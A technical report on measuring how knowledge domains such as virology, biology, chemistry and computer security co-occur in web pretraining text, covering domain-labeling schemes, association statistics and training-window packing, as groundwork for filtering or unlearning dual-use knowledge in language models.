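# How Knowledge Domains Co-occur in Web Pretraining Text, and What That Predicts About Specialization in Language Models

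## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Large language models learn mostly from text collected from the web, where subjects such as virology, chemistry and computer security appear together on some pages and not on others. A page on how a company manufactures a vaccine, for example, contains some virology (which virus, grown in which cells), some general biology (how an immune system responds) and some chemistry (how to purify the product and keep it stable). A page on how to install software patches contains none of the three. One network trains on both pages, along with billions of others, and uses the same set of adjustable numbers to process them all. Does training lead the network to handle virology in one part of itself and chemistry in another? Can we predict this by counting which subjects appear together in the text?

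### Web text and next-token training

A language model first trains on a pretraining corpus, most of which starts out as a crawl, a bulk copy of public web pages. Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes crawls for anyone to use, released one for November 2026 with 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes uncompressed. Developers discard most of this material. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final training mix has 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Web pages supply 76% of them, and most of the rest come from academic PDFs and computer code.

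The team also raised the share of science and software pages and repeated the highest-quality pages up to seven times. The mix is therefore a poor sample of the web, and an analyst predicting something about a network should count subjects in the mix rather than the crawl.

A domain is a subject area of knowledge, such as virology or chemistry. This report does not use the word to mean a website's address. Web corpora come without domain labels, so researchers have to add them afterwards. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes these corpora as trillions of tokens without an inherent structure. They lack structure because a crawler collects whatever passes its filters.

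A document is one item in the corpus, usually the text of one web page. In the pool of web pages behind Olmo 3, the average document has about 840 tokens. Training software rarely presents documents singly. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the record of a fully auditable training run, describes a common arrangement in which the software joins documents end to end with a separator between them, then slices the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. One window would hold nearly five pages of average length. The OPEN-1B network can also use earlier tokens from across the separator, so it may have access to a page on viruses while it processes the patch page that happens to come next. Because two domains can share a window by accident, anyone who claims that they "occur together" needs to specify the unit of text, such as the token, passage, document or website.

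Training itself consists of guessing the next token. Given the start of a sentence about growing a virus in a laboratory, the network assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Its loss on that guess is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{tokens so far})$$

The loss is 0.69 when the network gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when that probability is 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly changes the network's adjustable numbers, its weights, in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The loss has no term for subject matter, so the network learns facts about virology because they help it predict the next token on pages that contain virology.

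### Network units and specialization

The weights connect small computing elements called neurons, which sit in layers. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, passes the sum through a simple function and sends the result onward. The models trained in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) are tiny by current standards, at 254 million weights, but each still has 16 layers of 4,096 neurons, about 65,000 in all. Some larger models, called mixture-of-experts models, group their neurons into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few experts for each token. The term "network unit" covers both neurons and experts.

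A unit, or a group of units, specializes in a domain when it is used for that domain and little else. For example, a neuron specializes in virology if it responds strongly to text about viruses and hardly at all to other text, and if switching it off makes the network worse at predicting virology pages but doesn't affect its other predictions. A neuron that responds to any mention of living things does not specialize in virology, and neither does one that also responds to an unrelated subject such as tax law. A neuron's response doesn't always match its effect, since switching off a neuron that responds only to virology may not make the network's predictions any worse. "Little else" is a matter of degree, so an analyst has to set a threshold before looking at the results.

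Specialization is easy to confuse with localization, which is where in the network's weights a piece of knowledge is stored. Virology might be well localized, stored in a few hundred neurons, while those same neurons are also used for chemistry. Wybitul and colleagues call this overlap entanglement, meaning that two domains share representations, processing pathways or weights. Locating virology therefore does not show a developer what else is stored in the same neurons.

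Training could favor either shared or separate units for two domains. "Protein", "concentration" and "sterile" mean much the same in virology as in chemistry, so a unit that serves both domains means the network doesn't have to learn the same thing twice. But "virus" means different things on a page about vaccines and a page about software patches, and different words follow it, so distinguishing the domains improves the network's predictions. How much each consideration matters for a given pair of domains should depend on how the pair is distributed across the corpus, which is the reason for counting co-occurrences.

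### Correlated, nested and inseparable domains

When people say that two domains "go together" in web text, they may mean any of three things. We can distinguish these meanings by sorting 1,000 pages into four piles: those with both domains, only the first, only the second, and neither. In the made-up counts below, the first domain is always biology, which appears on 250 pages.

| Relation | Second domain | Both | Biology only | Second domain only | Neither |
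|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Sport | 50 | 200 | 150 | 600 |
| Correlated | Chemistry | 50 | 200 | 75 | 675 |
| Nested | Virology | 50 | 200 | 0 | 750 |
| Inseparable | Chemistry, in a corpus of vaccine and patch pages only | 250 | 0 | 0 | 750 |

The proportions in the first three rows come from *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which built similar toy data to study a tool for interpreting the internals of networks.

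Two domains are correlated when the presence of one changes the chance of finding the other. In the table, chemistry appears on 20% of pages with biology and 10% of pages without it, so it is twice as likely to appear when biology is present. Many pages still contain only one of the two, such as a field guide to birds or a page on making steel. Domains can also be negatively correlated, which means they appear together less often than they would by chance.

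Nesting is a stricter, directional relation. All virology is biology, so no page contains virology without biology, but many contain biology without virology. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of a golden retriever, which is a kind of dog, which is a kind of animal. Its synthetic data generator has separate settings for correlation and hierarchy. Under the hierarchy setting, a "child" concept can be active only when its "parent" is, whatever the correlations.

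Two domains are inseparable when neither appears on a page without the other, so both "only" piles are empty. If a corpus contained only vaccine pages and patch pages like the two in the opening example, biology and chemistry would appear on exactly the same pages. This overlap would be a property of the corpus, not of the two sciences. A network trained on it would never see a page of biology without chemistry. But because the network predicts one token at a time, it can still learn to tell the domains apart by passage, for example when a paragraph on growing cells comes before one on solvents in the vaccine page.

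The first three rows have the same values in the "both" and "biology only" columns. An analyst who collected only biology pages would find the second domain on 50 out of 250 pages in all three cases, and would need the pages outside biology to tell independence from correlation or nesting.

A single correlation coefficient also can't distinguish nested domains from partly overlapping ones. It is 0.40 for the nested row, and it is also 0.40 for two domains that each appear on 250 pages and share 137 of them. Neither of those two is nested in the other, since each appears on 113 pages without the other. The difference may matter a good deal for networks. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory in which whether neurons each represent one quantity depends on which combinations of values occur at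 all. The theory doesn't require statistical independence. The relevant condition is range independence, which roughly means that the extremes of one quantity occur with the extremes of the other.

A pile can also be empty because of how the pages were labeled. Wettig and colleagues assign each page exactly one of 24 topics, which suits their purpose of choosing the proportions of a training mix. But under such labels no page can have two topics, so the vaccine page counts towards one subject and not the others.

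### Why developers want to know

The question matters in practice because some knowledge is both useful and dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that AI systems can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. The problem is harder for open-weight models because anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall them after release. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds that any limit on biological, chemical or cyber knowledge in such a model has to survive further training by whoever downloads it.

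The same knowledge has ordinary uses. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that what a company must know to make a vaccine overlaps with what someone would need to make a biological weapon. Computer security skills also help both defenders and attackers. A developer would like to remove the dangerous knowledge and keep medicine, chemistry and the rest of biology. In this research, the domain to remove is called the forget domain, and the domains to keep are called retain domains. Retain domains close in subject to the forget domain are called adjacent. Wybitul and colleagues used English Wikipedia, with biology (about 3.7% of the training tokens) as the forget domain and medicine, chemistry and earth science as adjacent domains.

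One way to do it is to filter the corpus before training. The British AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examines this safeguard for models of proteins, and developers of language models have tried it on text. A filter that works on whole documents must either delete the vaccine page, including its chemistry, or keep it, including its virology. How much benign text the filter removes, and how much of the forget domain it misses, therefore depends directly on how the domains share documents. Filtering smaller passages doesn't remove the difficulty, because hazardous and benign knowledge "share vocabulary, concepts, and causal structures" (*Mark, Don't Erase*, 2026), and a list of forbidden keywords will not separate them.

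The alternative, called unlearning, is to train first and remove the knowledge afterwards. A simple version adjusts the weights to raise the loss on forget text, while training further on retain text to keep the loss there low. When a weight affects predictions on both kinds of text, the change that spoils a prediction about viruses also spoils one about proteins, and the retain text may not include the pages that would have repaired the damage. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how updates spread through shared weights and degrade benign science.

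If virology had its own units, a developer could switch those off and leave the others as they were. One training run could then produce two models, one with the dual-use knowledge and one without (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025). Roland and colleagues caution that where a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a desired one, clean separation may be impossible by any method. Before anyone pays for a training run, the training text can help show whether virology and its neighbouring fields overlap that heavily.

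### The order of work

The analyst first labels each stretch of text with every domain it contains, then fills the four piles for every pair of domains, using more than one unit of text, and compares the counts with those expected if the domains were independent. Pairwise counts can miss relationships that depend on a third domain. For example, virology may be associated with chemistry only on pages that also concern medicine. A statistical model of whole documents that allows many subjects in each can estimate how subjects vary together without needing a fixed list of them.

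The next step is prediction, which needs a theory linking the pattern of domains in text to the arrangement of units in a network, and the counts alone don't provide one. The analyst should write down the prediction for named pairs, such as virology and general biology or virology and computer security, before anyone looks inside a network. An experimenter can then test it by finding which units in trained networks respond to each domain and what stops working when those units are switched off. Ordinary networks are the fairest subjects because their developers didn't decide where each domain would go. In networks built with removable modules, the developer assigns a domain to a part from the start, so these networks can show that separation is possible but not that it would have happened without that assignment.

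## Assigning domain labels to web text

Before measuring how domains co-occur, an analyst has to decide which domains to count and which pages contain each one. The labels must treat virology, general biology, chemistry and computer security as separate domains, and a page must be able to have several labels. Researchers built the large public labeling schemes to choose training data, and none fully meets both requirements.

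### Broad topics designed by hand

WebOrganizer, the scheme Wettig and colleagues use, assigns every web page one of 24 topics, such as Health or Politics, and one of 24 formats, such as Tutorial or User Review. A recipe and a restaurant review share the topic Food & Dining but differ in format. The team based the categories partly on existing lists, including the web directory Curlie, Google's advertising categories and Wikipedia's ontology. They then used the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to label sample pages with draft categories, and merged or redefined categories where its labels were uncertain. To keep the list short and give every category a reasonable amount of text, they folded rarer subjects into larger ones.

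Running a model of that size on a whole corpus would cost too much, so the team used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's answers. A cheaper Llama model labeled a million pages, and the 405B model relabeled 100,000 of them. The team trained a classifier with 140 million weights on the cheaper model's labels, then on 80,000 of the better labels from the 405B model. The classifier then labeled a corpus of 200 billion tokens drawn from Common Crawl.

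The small classifier chose the same topic as the large model on 93.5% of test pages, and on 87.1% for its worst topic. These figures leave out the hardest pages, because they cover only the 86% where the large model assigned at least 75% probability to one topic. The other 14% probably include many pages about two subjects, which matter most for co-occurrence.

The topics are also too broad. Science & Technology (4.1% of tokens) covers biology, chemistry, mathematics, physics, statistics and engineering, so counting these labels can't show whether biology and chemistry appear together. Virology could fall under Science & Technology or Health (6.5%), which includes medicine. The definitions don't mention computer security, so a page on security patches might go to Software or Software Development.

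Splitting Science & Technology into disciplines would fix only part of this, because each page would still get only its most prominent topic. The model produces a probability for each topic, but these probabilities measure uncertainty about the single best topic, not how much of the page each topic covers. A page that is two-thirds medicine and one-third chemistry could get 99% for Health. Wettig and colleagues suggest finer scientific categories and several labels per page as future work.

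### Decimal subject codes

Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) at Essential AI labeled 23.6 billion web documents, or 24 trillion tokens, by subject in *Essential-Web v1.0*. They used the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain relative of the Dewey Decimal Classification used in libraries. Each added digit narrows the subject: 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. Every document gets a primary code and, if it fits two subjects, a secondary one. The dataset also has labels for format, difficulty and quality.

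According to Everybody's Libraries' *About the Free Decimal Correspondence*, the librarian John Mark Ockerbloom based the system on the 1922 edition of Dewey's classification and added newer subjects such as computer science. Its numbers should usually match modern Dewey numbers, but Ockerbloom doesn't guarantee it. *Free Decimal Correspondence* (Ockerbloom, 2009) defines a subject for every whole number that Dewey uses, and for some decimal numbers.

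This matters because virology and computer security are both identified by digits after the decimal point. LibraryThing, a book-cataloging site whose decimal scheme draws partly on Ockerbloom's, puts viruses at 579.2 and computer security at 005.8. OCLC's *Dewey Decimal Classification* (2013) also puts security measures for computer communications at 005.8, separate from the rest of networking, which is at 004.6. Hojel and colleagues report the shares below for web documents.

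| Domain | Code | Published share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 51 | about 0.5% |
| Chemistry | 54 | none |
| Biology | 57 | none |
| Virology | 579.2 | none |
| Computer science and software | 004 and 005 | about 7.5% |
| Computer security | 005.8 | none |

An analyst can count the missing shares for biology and chemistry from the released labels, and Essential AI offers a trillion-token sample already divided by two-digit code. Virology and security are harder to count because virology shares the three-digit code 579 with bacteria, fungi and algae, and security shares 005 with most other software topics. Some labels go past the decimal point, such as 005.1 for programming, which the team's filters select, but the team measured label quality only down to three digits.

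The codes can also split a subject. LibraryThing's Spanish site lists viruses under 576.6, while the main site uses 576 for genetics and evolution. A labeling model that had learned both conventions would file some virology pages under genetics. It also helps to check the code table before writing a query, because two of the Essential-Web filters give different codes for systems programming, 005.3 and 005.4.

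### How far the codes can be trusted

Essential-Web's labels also come from distillation. Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, labeled 104.6 million documents, and a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce those labels. The small model was fifty times faster but still needed about 90,000 GPU-hours to label the full corpus.

To test the labels, Hojel and colleagues compared them with those of two other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,017 random documents. They used a variant of Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed rate of agreement, $P_o$, for the rate expected by chance, $P_e$:

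$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Qwen2.5-32B, the teacher model, scored 0.88 on one-digit codes, 0.81 on two-digit codes and 0.64 on three-digit codes. The small model did almost exactly as well, scoring 0.63 at three digits, so distillation added almost none of the disagreement at that level. Even DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, dropped from 0.92 at one digit to 0.71 at three.

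Even 0.64 overstates how well the annotators agreed on co-occurrence, because the team counted two annotators as agreeing if they shared at least one label. If one annotator labels a page virology and medicine, and another labels it medicine and chemistry, they count as agreeing even though they disagree about which two domains the page combines. The team also devised a stricter version that would give this case one-third credit, but they didn't report its scores.

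The random test set also has few pages on rare subjects. Mathematics makes up about 0.5% of documents, so a random sample of 2,017 would include about ten mathematics pages. The team therefore tested a second set of 871 documents weighted towards science and technology, and the teacher's agreement at three digits was 0.60. Neither figure measures how well the labels work for virology.

Human labels may be no more reliable than model labels. Six people labeled 1,150 documents between them for subject, format, reasoning depth and education level. Averaged over these four categories, kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, compared with 0.81 between Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Each person also agreed with the models more than with the other people. The models may make fewer labeling errors, but they may also share biases from similar training, which could lead them to agree on the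 same mistakes.

Hojel and colleagues also applied their codes to FineMath 3+, a dataset that other researchers had built with a classifier for mathematics pages. Only 61.9% of its documents had mathematics as a primary or secondary label. Physics, economics and applied physics were common among the rest. By contrast, the teacher model gave the mathematics code to 98.0% of documents from 42 websites that the team had checked by hand and found to be almost purely mathematical.

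Subject codes record what a page is about, so a page of mechanics problems is coded as physics even though it is full of algebra. The low figure for FineMath therefore doesn't mean that the labeler fails to recognize mathematics. A network also has to predict the knowledge that a page uses, and an analyst who counted only subject codes would miss much of the mathematics inside physics, and presumably much of the chemistry inside virology.

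Limiting each page to two codes causes a similar loss. A page on vaccine manufacturing might get 579 for microorganisms and 54 for chemistry. The page can still be counted under biology, because 579 begins with 57, but a fourth domain such as medicine could not be recorded. The shared prefix also makes virology part of biology by definition, so finding that the two are nested would reflect the codes, not the web.

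Labels miss more of the content in long documents, because the labeling model receives only three excerpts from any document over 30,000 characters, taken from the beginning, a random place in the middle and the end. A chapter on viruses in a long report could go unlabeled. Labeling passages, or even single tokens, avoids this problem.

### Keywords, Wikipedia topics and clusters

Keyword matching takes the least compute and can label a page with any number of domains, but it can mislabel pages when a keyword has two meanings. "Virus", "infection" and "host" all appear on pages about computer security, so a virology list containing them would make virology and security appear to co-occur very often, even though one would expect these two domains to be the most separate in this analysis.

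Hojel and colleagues tested a fastText classifier, which resembles a learned keyword list because it scores sequences of one to four words. At a loose threshold, it caught 98.5% of documents from the hand-checked mathematics sites but kept 47.9% of the whole crawl. At a stricter threshold, it kept 3.8% of the crawl but caught only 74.6% of those documents. The subject code caught 98.0% of them while keeping 0.5% of the crawl. The team describes its fastText models as simple baselines, and repeated rounds of training would improve them, but the size of the gap is a good reason not to use word lists for final labels.

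Volunteer editors put most Wikipedia articles in several categories, so an article on biochemistry can count as both biology and chemistry. Wybitul and colleagues could define their biology, medicine and chemistry domains this way because their models trained on Wikipedia. But encyclopedia articles are an unusual kind of web text. In WebOrganizer's corpus, the Knowledge Article format, which includes Wikipedia, has 3.6% of the tokens, compared with 22.9% for personal blogs and 11.5% for product pages. An analyst could train a classifier on Wikipedia's categories and run it on the web, but would need to check it on blogs and product pages. Co-occurrence measured within Wikipedia also reflects how editors divide subjects into articles.

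Clustering groups documents without a list of domains. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, placing documents with similar content close together. The k-means algorithm then chooses a set number of center points, assigns each document to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Wettig and colleagues did this with 24 clusters on their 200-billion-token corpus. They compared the clusters with their own topic and format labels using normalized mutual information (NMI), which runs from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for labels that determine each other. NMI was about 0.46 with topic and 0.13 with format. With 576 clusters, the values changed by no more than 0.03.

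Document clusters loosely follow subject matter, but they are a poor basis for measuring co-occurrence. K-means puts each document in exactly one cluster, so two clusters can never appear in the same document, whatever the text contains. Co-occurrence can also shape the clusters themselves. If many pages combine virology and chemistry, k-means may give those pages their own cluster, and the analyst would see a single domain, such as "vaccine production", rather than two that co-occur. Clustering is more useful for finding subjects that a hand-made list has missed.

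### How wrong labels distort the counts

Broad labels are reliable, but they combine subjects that an analyst may need to separate. For example, a page about software for comparing virus genomes might get the Dewey classes 579 (microorganisms) and 005 (programming and security). An analyst who treats 005 as security would wrongly count the page as a mixture of virology and security. Finer labels separate programming from security, but annotators agree on them less often, and the resulting errors can create false co-occurrences or hide real ones.

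An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in a corpus of 100,000 pages, 1,000 contain virology, 2,000 security and 5,000 biology. All the virology pages also contain biology, and none contains security. A labeler decides on each domain separately, and its errors on different domains are unrelated. It finds 90% of the pages that contain a domain and wrongly adds the label to 1% of the pages that don't.

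| Pair | Both, true | Both, labeled | Virology only, true | Virology only, labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology and security | 0 | 37 | 1,000 | 1,853 |
| Virology and biology | 1,000 | 856 | 0 | 1,034 |

No page in this corpus covers both virology and security, but the labeler assigns both labels to 37 pages. Every virology page is also a biology page, but more than half the pages labeled virology have no biology label. Most of the distortion comes from the labeler's 1% false-positive rate. Applied to the 99,000 pages without virology, that rate produces 990 false virology labels, more than the 900 correct ones. The rarer the domain, the larger the share of its labels that are false. False and missed labels also create combinations that never occur in the corpus, and Dorrell and colleagues' theory depends on which combinations occur at all.

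In practice, labeling errors are usually correlated. A labeler that takes the word "virus" as a sign of virology will mislabel security pages in particular, which creates far more false mixing than the table shows. A labeler that must choose one subject per page instead hides real mixing, as when it labels a page on viral disease as medicine alone even though the page also covers virology.

An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them. If a labeler finds a fraction $s$ of the pages containing a domain and wrongly labels a fraction $f$ of the others, then the labeled share $q$ depends on the true share $p$ as follows:

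$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, 1.89% of pages have the virology label, and the formula recovers the true share of 1%. But for rare domains, the correction is sensitive to small errors in $f$. If the analyst had estimated $f$ as 1.2% instead of 1%, the formula would give 0.78%. Correcting a count of pairs also requires knowing how often the labeler makes both errors on the same page.

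For the four domains here, a sensible compromise is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each. A large model can answer these questions for a sample of pages, using written definitions that settle awkward cases such as computer viruses, and a small classifier can learn from its answers. This keeps WebOrganizer's method but no longer limits each page to one label. It needn't take as much computation as Essential-Web, because counting how often domains co-occur doesn't require labeling a whole corpus. A random sample of a million pages would include about 1,000 examples of a combination that occurs on 0.1% of pages.

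Someone should then read pages from each labeled group, especially the small ones. In the example above, reading the 37 pages labeled both virology and security would show that none of them combines the two. Missed pages are harder to find, since only 100 of the 98,110 pages without the virology label are about virology. Checking the labeler on known virology websites, as Hojel and colleagues did for mathematics, gives an estimate of how many it misses. That estimate is probably too low, because pages on specialist sites are easier to label than pages where only one paragraph is about virology.

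## Measuring how often domains appear together

After labeling a corpus, an analyst can measure how strongly two domains are associated. *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (Williams, 2022) cites a survey that lists 21 statistics for this. On the same data, some of them are high and others are close to zero.

For example, in a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 20,000 contain biology, 1,000 contain virology and 900 contain both. "Biology" here means general biology, such as how cells and immune systems work, so a document can contain virology without biology, as a notice about travel rules during an outbreak might.

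| | Virology | No virology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 900 | 19,100 | 20,000 |
| No biology | 100 | 979,900 | 980,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

### Joint and conditional frequency

The joint frequency is the share of all documents that contain both domains:

$$p(b,v) = \frac{900}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.0009$$

The joint frequency of two domains can never be larger than the frequency of the rarer one, so it is always small when one domain is rare. It is also a poor measure of how closely the domains are linked. A closely linked pair could have a joint frequency of 0.0009, but so would two unrelated domains that each appear in 3% of documents (0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009).

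The conditional frequency is the share of one domain's documents that also contain the other. It has a different value in each direction:

$$p(b \mid v) = \frac{p(b,v)}{p(v)} = \frac{900}{1{,}000} = 90\%, \qquad p(v \mid b) = \frac{p(b,v)}{p(b)} = \frac{900}{20{,}000} = 4.5\%$$

Biology appears in 90% of virology documents, but virology appears in only 4.5% of biology documents. The two figures differ by a factor of 20 because biology is 20 times as common as virology. Rarity doesn't lower conditional frequency the way it lowers joint frequency, but a conditional frequency still has to be compared with how common the domain is across all documents. The 90% is striking because only 2% of all documents contain biology. If 90% of all documents contained biology, the same figure would mean that the two domains were independent.

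### Lift, PMI and NPMI

Lift builds in the baseline. It divides the joint frequency by the value it would have if the domains were independent:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{p(b,v)}{p(b)\,p(v)} = \frac{0.0009}{0.02 \times 0.001} = 45$$

If the two domains were independent, they would appear together in 20 documents, but they appear together in 900, which is a lift of 45. Lift is the same in both directions. Of the documents containing the rarer domain, 90% also contain the more common one, which is 45 times its overall rate of 2%. Of the documents containing the more common domain, 4.5% also contain the rarer one, which is 45 times its overall rate of 0.1%.

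Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of lift. It is 0 for independent domains, positive for domains that appear together more often than expected by chance, and negative for domains that appear together less often. In the example, PMI is 3.81 with natural logarithms and 5.49 with base-2 logarithms, so an analyst needs to state the base.

Rare domains can reach much higher values of lift and PMI than common ones. Lift can't exceed one divided by the frequency of the more common domain, which is 50 here. Two domains that always appeared together would have a lift of 50 if they were in 20,000 documents, and 100,000 if they were in only ten. Williams shows the same effect in data on vaccination and deaths from smallpox in Sheffield. Rescaling the table so that half the people were unvaccinated and half died, without changing the underlying association, lowered the PMI between being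 unvaccinated and dying from 2.30 to 0.71.

Small counts make this worse. If two domains each appear in ten of the million documents and share one, their lift is 10,000, even though the evidence is a single document that might be mislabeled. *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) criticizes PMI in general for using only probabilities, regardless of how much evidence is behind them. Researchers looking for drug side effects have the same problem, because they use lift to flag drugs and reactions that appear together in reports. One of their remedies, which Williams describes, assumes that most pairs are unrelated and pulls each estimate towards a lift of 1. The pull is strong when the count is one and negligible when it is 900.

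A rougher check is to treat a count of $n$ as uncertain by about $2\sqrt{n}$. That puts the count of 900 documents between 840 and 960, and the lift between 42 and 48. In a sample a hundredth the size, with nine shared documents, the lift could be anywhere from 15 to 75.

Lift also depends on what else is in the corpus. Adding nine million pages of sport and cooking that contain neither domain raises the lift between biology and virology from 45 to 450. Filtering out mostly non-scientific pages lowers the lift between scientific domains, so lifts from a raw crawl and a final training mix aren't comparable.

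Normalized PMI, or NPMI, puts PMI on a fixed scale by dividing it by its largest possible value for that joint frequency:

$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(b,v)}{p(b)\,p(v)}}{-\log p(b,v)} = \frac{3.81}{7.01} \approx 0.54$$

NPMI is 1 when two domains appear only together, 0 when they are independent and −1 when they never share a document. The base of the logarithm cancels out. Normalizing reduces the effect of rarity but doesn't remove it. The extra nine million pages raise NPMI from 0.54 to 0.66. The two domains that share one document out of ten score 0.67, which is higher than the score for biology and virology.

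### Phi and NMI

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no labels. It uses the difference between the observed and expected joint frequencies, where lift uses their ratio:

$$\phi = \frac{p(b,v) - p(b)\,p(v)}{\sqrt{p(b)\,(1-p(b))\;p(v)\,(1-p(v))}} = \frac{0.00088}{0.00443} \approx 0.20$$

Phi reaches 1 only if the two domains appear in exactly the same documents, which is impossible when one domain is 20 times as common as the other. Even if all 1,000 virology documents contained biology, phi would be only 0.22. A phi of 0.20 is therefore about 90% of the maximum for this pair, though it may look weak on a scale that ends at 1.

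Normalized mutual information, or NMI, starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain a label is before anyone looks at the document:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x)$$

Virology has low entropy in this corpus because guessing "no virology" is right 99.9% of the time. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one label when the other becomes known. To calculate it, we work out a PMI for each of the four cells of the table, not only the cell with both domains, and average the four values, weighting each by the cell's share of the documents, $p_c$:

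$$I(B;V) = \sum_{c=1}^{4} p_c \times \text{PMI}_c, \qquad \text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(B;V)}{H(B) + H(V)}$$

With natural logarithms, the biology label has an entropy of 0.0980 and the virology label 0.0079. Their mutual information is 0.0032, which gives an NMI of about 0.06. Knowing whether a document contains biology removes 41% of the uncertainty about virology, but knowing whether it contains virology removes only 3% of the uncertainty about biology. NMI is close to the lower figure because biology's entropy, which is twelve times virology's, makes up most of the denominator.

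Mutual information tends to be low for rare domains. In the smallpox data, it rose from 0.11 to 0.31 under the same rescaling that lowered PMI. NMI corrects for some of this, and adding the nine million irrelevant pages to the corpus barely changes it, from 0.061 to 0.068. But it stays low whenever one domain is much more common than the other. Wettig and colleagues and *Essential-Web v1.0* use the version of NMI defined above. Williams describes another version, which divides the mutual information by the joint entropy of the two labels and gives 0.03 for the same table.

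### Why one table supports opposite conclusions

Suppose the invented corpus also has 20,000 documents on security, none of which contain virology. The table below compares the security and virology pair with the biology and virology pair. The middle column gives the values if every virology document contained biology.

| Statistic | Biology and virology | If all virology documents contained biology | Security and virology |
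|---|---|---|---|
| Share of virology documents with the other domain | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Share of the other domain's documents with virology | 4.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Lift | 45 | 50 | 0 |
| PMI (natural logarithm) | 3.81 | 3.91 | −∞ |
| NPMI | 0.54 | 0.57 | −1 |
| Phi | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.005 |
| NMI | 0.061 | 0.074 | 0.0004 |

Biology and virology have a lift of 45, which an analyst would probably read as a strong link, but an NMI of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, which an analyst would probably read as near independence. The two measures differ because lift compares the 900 shared documents with the 20 expected by chance, whereas NMI measures how well each label predicts the other across the whole corpus. Virology predicts biology poorly because 95.5% of biology documents don't mention it.

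I worry more about the last column, where security and virology never share a document, although chance alone would give about 20 shared documents. Their phi and NMI are still almost exactly what independent domains would have. When two domains are rare, these measures can't distinguish domains that never appear together from domains that appear together as often as chance predicts, and that difference matters a great deal when predicting how a network will represent them.

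Publishing all four counts solves this problem. As Williams points out, a two-by-two table of proportions has three independent numbers, which are the frequency of each domain and a measure of their association. A single statistic can't recover all three, but anyone with the four counts can calculate every statistic above. The counts also show how much a result depends on a few labels. For example, if the 100 documents labeled virology but not biology are labeling errors, then every virology document is also a biology document.

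The four counts also allow a reader to work out what would happen under a different training mix. The odds ratio is useful here. It multiplies the "both" and "neither" counts and divides by the product of the two "only" counts:

$$\lambda = \frac{900 \times 979{,}900}{19{,}100 \times 100} \approx 462$$

An odds ratio of 1 means the two domains occur independently. If a developer repeats every biology document once, lift falls from 45 to about 24, but the odds ratio stays at 462. However, adding the nine million irrelevant pages would multiply the odds ratio by about ten, and it becomes infinite if either "only" cell is empty.

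### The choice of unit

All of these figures count documents, and they would change if an analyst counted passages or training windows instead. Suppose each document in the invented corpus splits into five passages, and biology appears in 40,000 of the 5,000,000 passages, virology in 2,000 and both in 1,000. If the training software packs documents at random into windows of five documents each, the results for windows can be calculated from the document counts.

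| Unit of text | Virology units that contain biology | Lift, biology and virology | Phi, biology and virology | Lift, security and virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 50% | 62.5 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Document | 90% | 45 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Window of five documents | 91% | 9.4 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

Biology appears in 90% of the documents that contain virology, but in only 50% of the passages that do. Lift is still higher for passages, because each domain appears in a smaller share of passages than of documents, which lowers the overlap expected by chance. Lifts for different units therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

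Packing pulls every lift towards 1. About 78 of the 200,000 windows contain both virology and security, although no document does. For rare domains and random packing, with $k$ documents in each window, the relation is roughly:

$$\text{lift}_{\text{window}} \approx 1 + \frac{\text{lift}_{\text{document}} - 1}{k}$$

Longer windows reduce the lift further. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes windows of about 16,000 tokens, which would hold about 20 web pages of 840 tokens each. At that length, a document-level lift of 45 would shrink to about 3.

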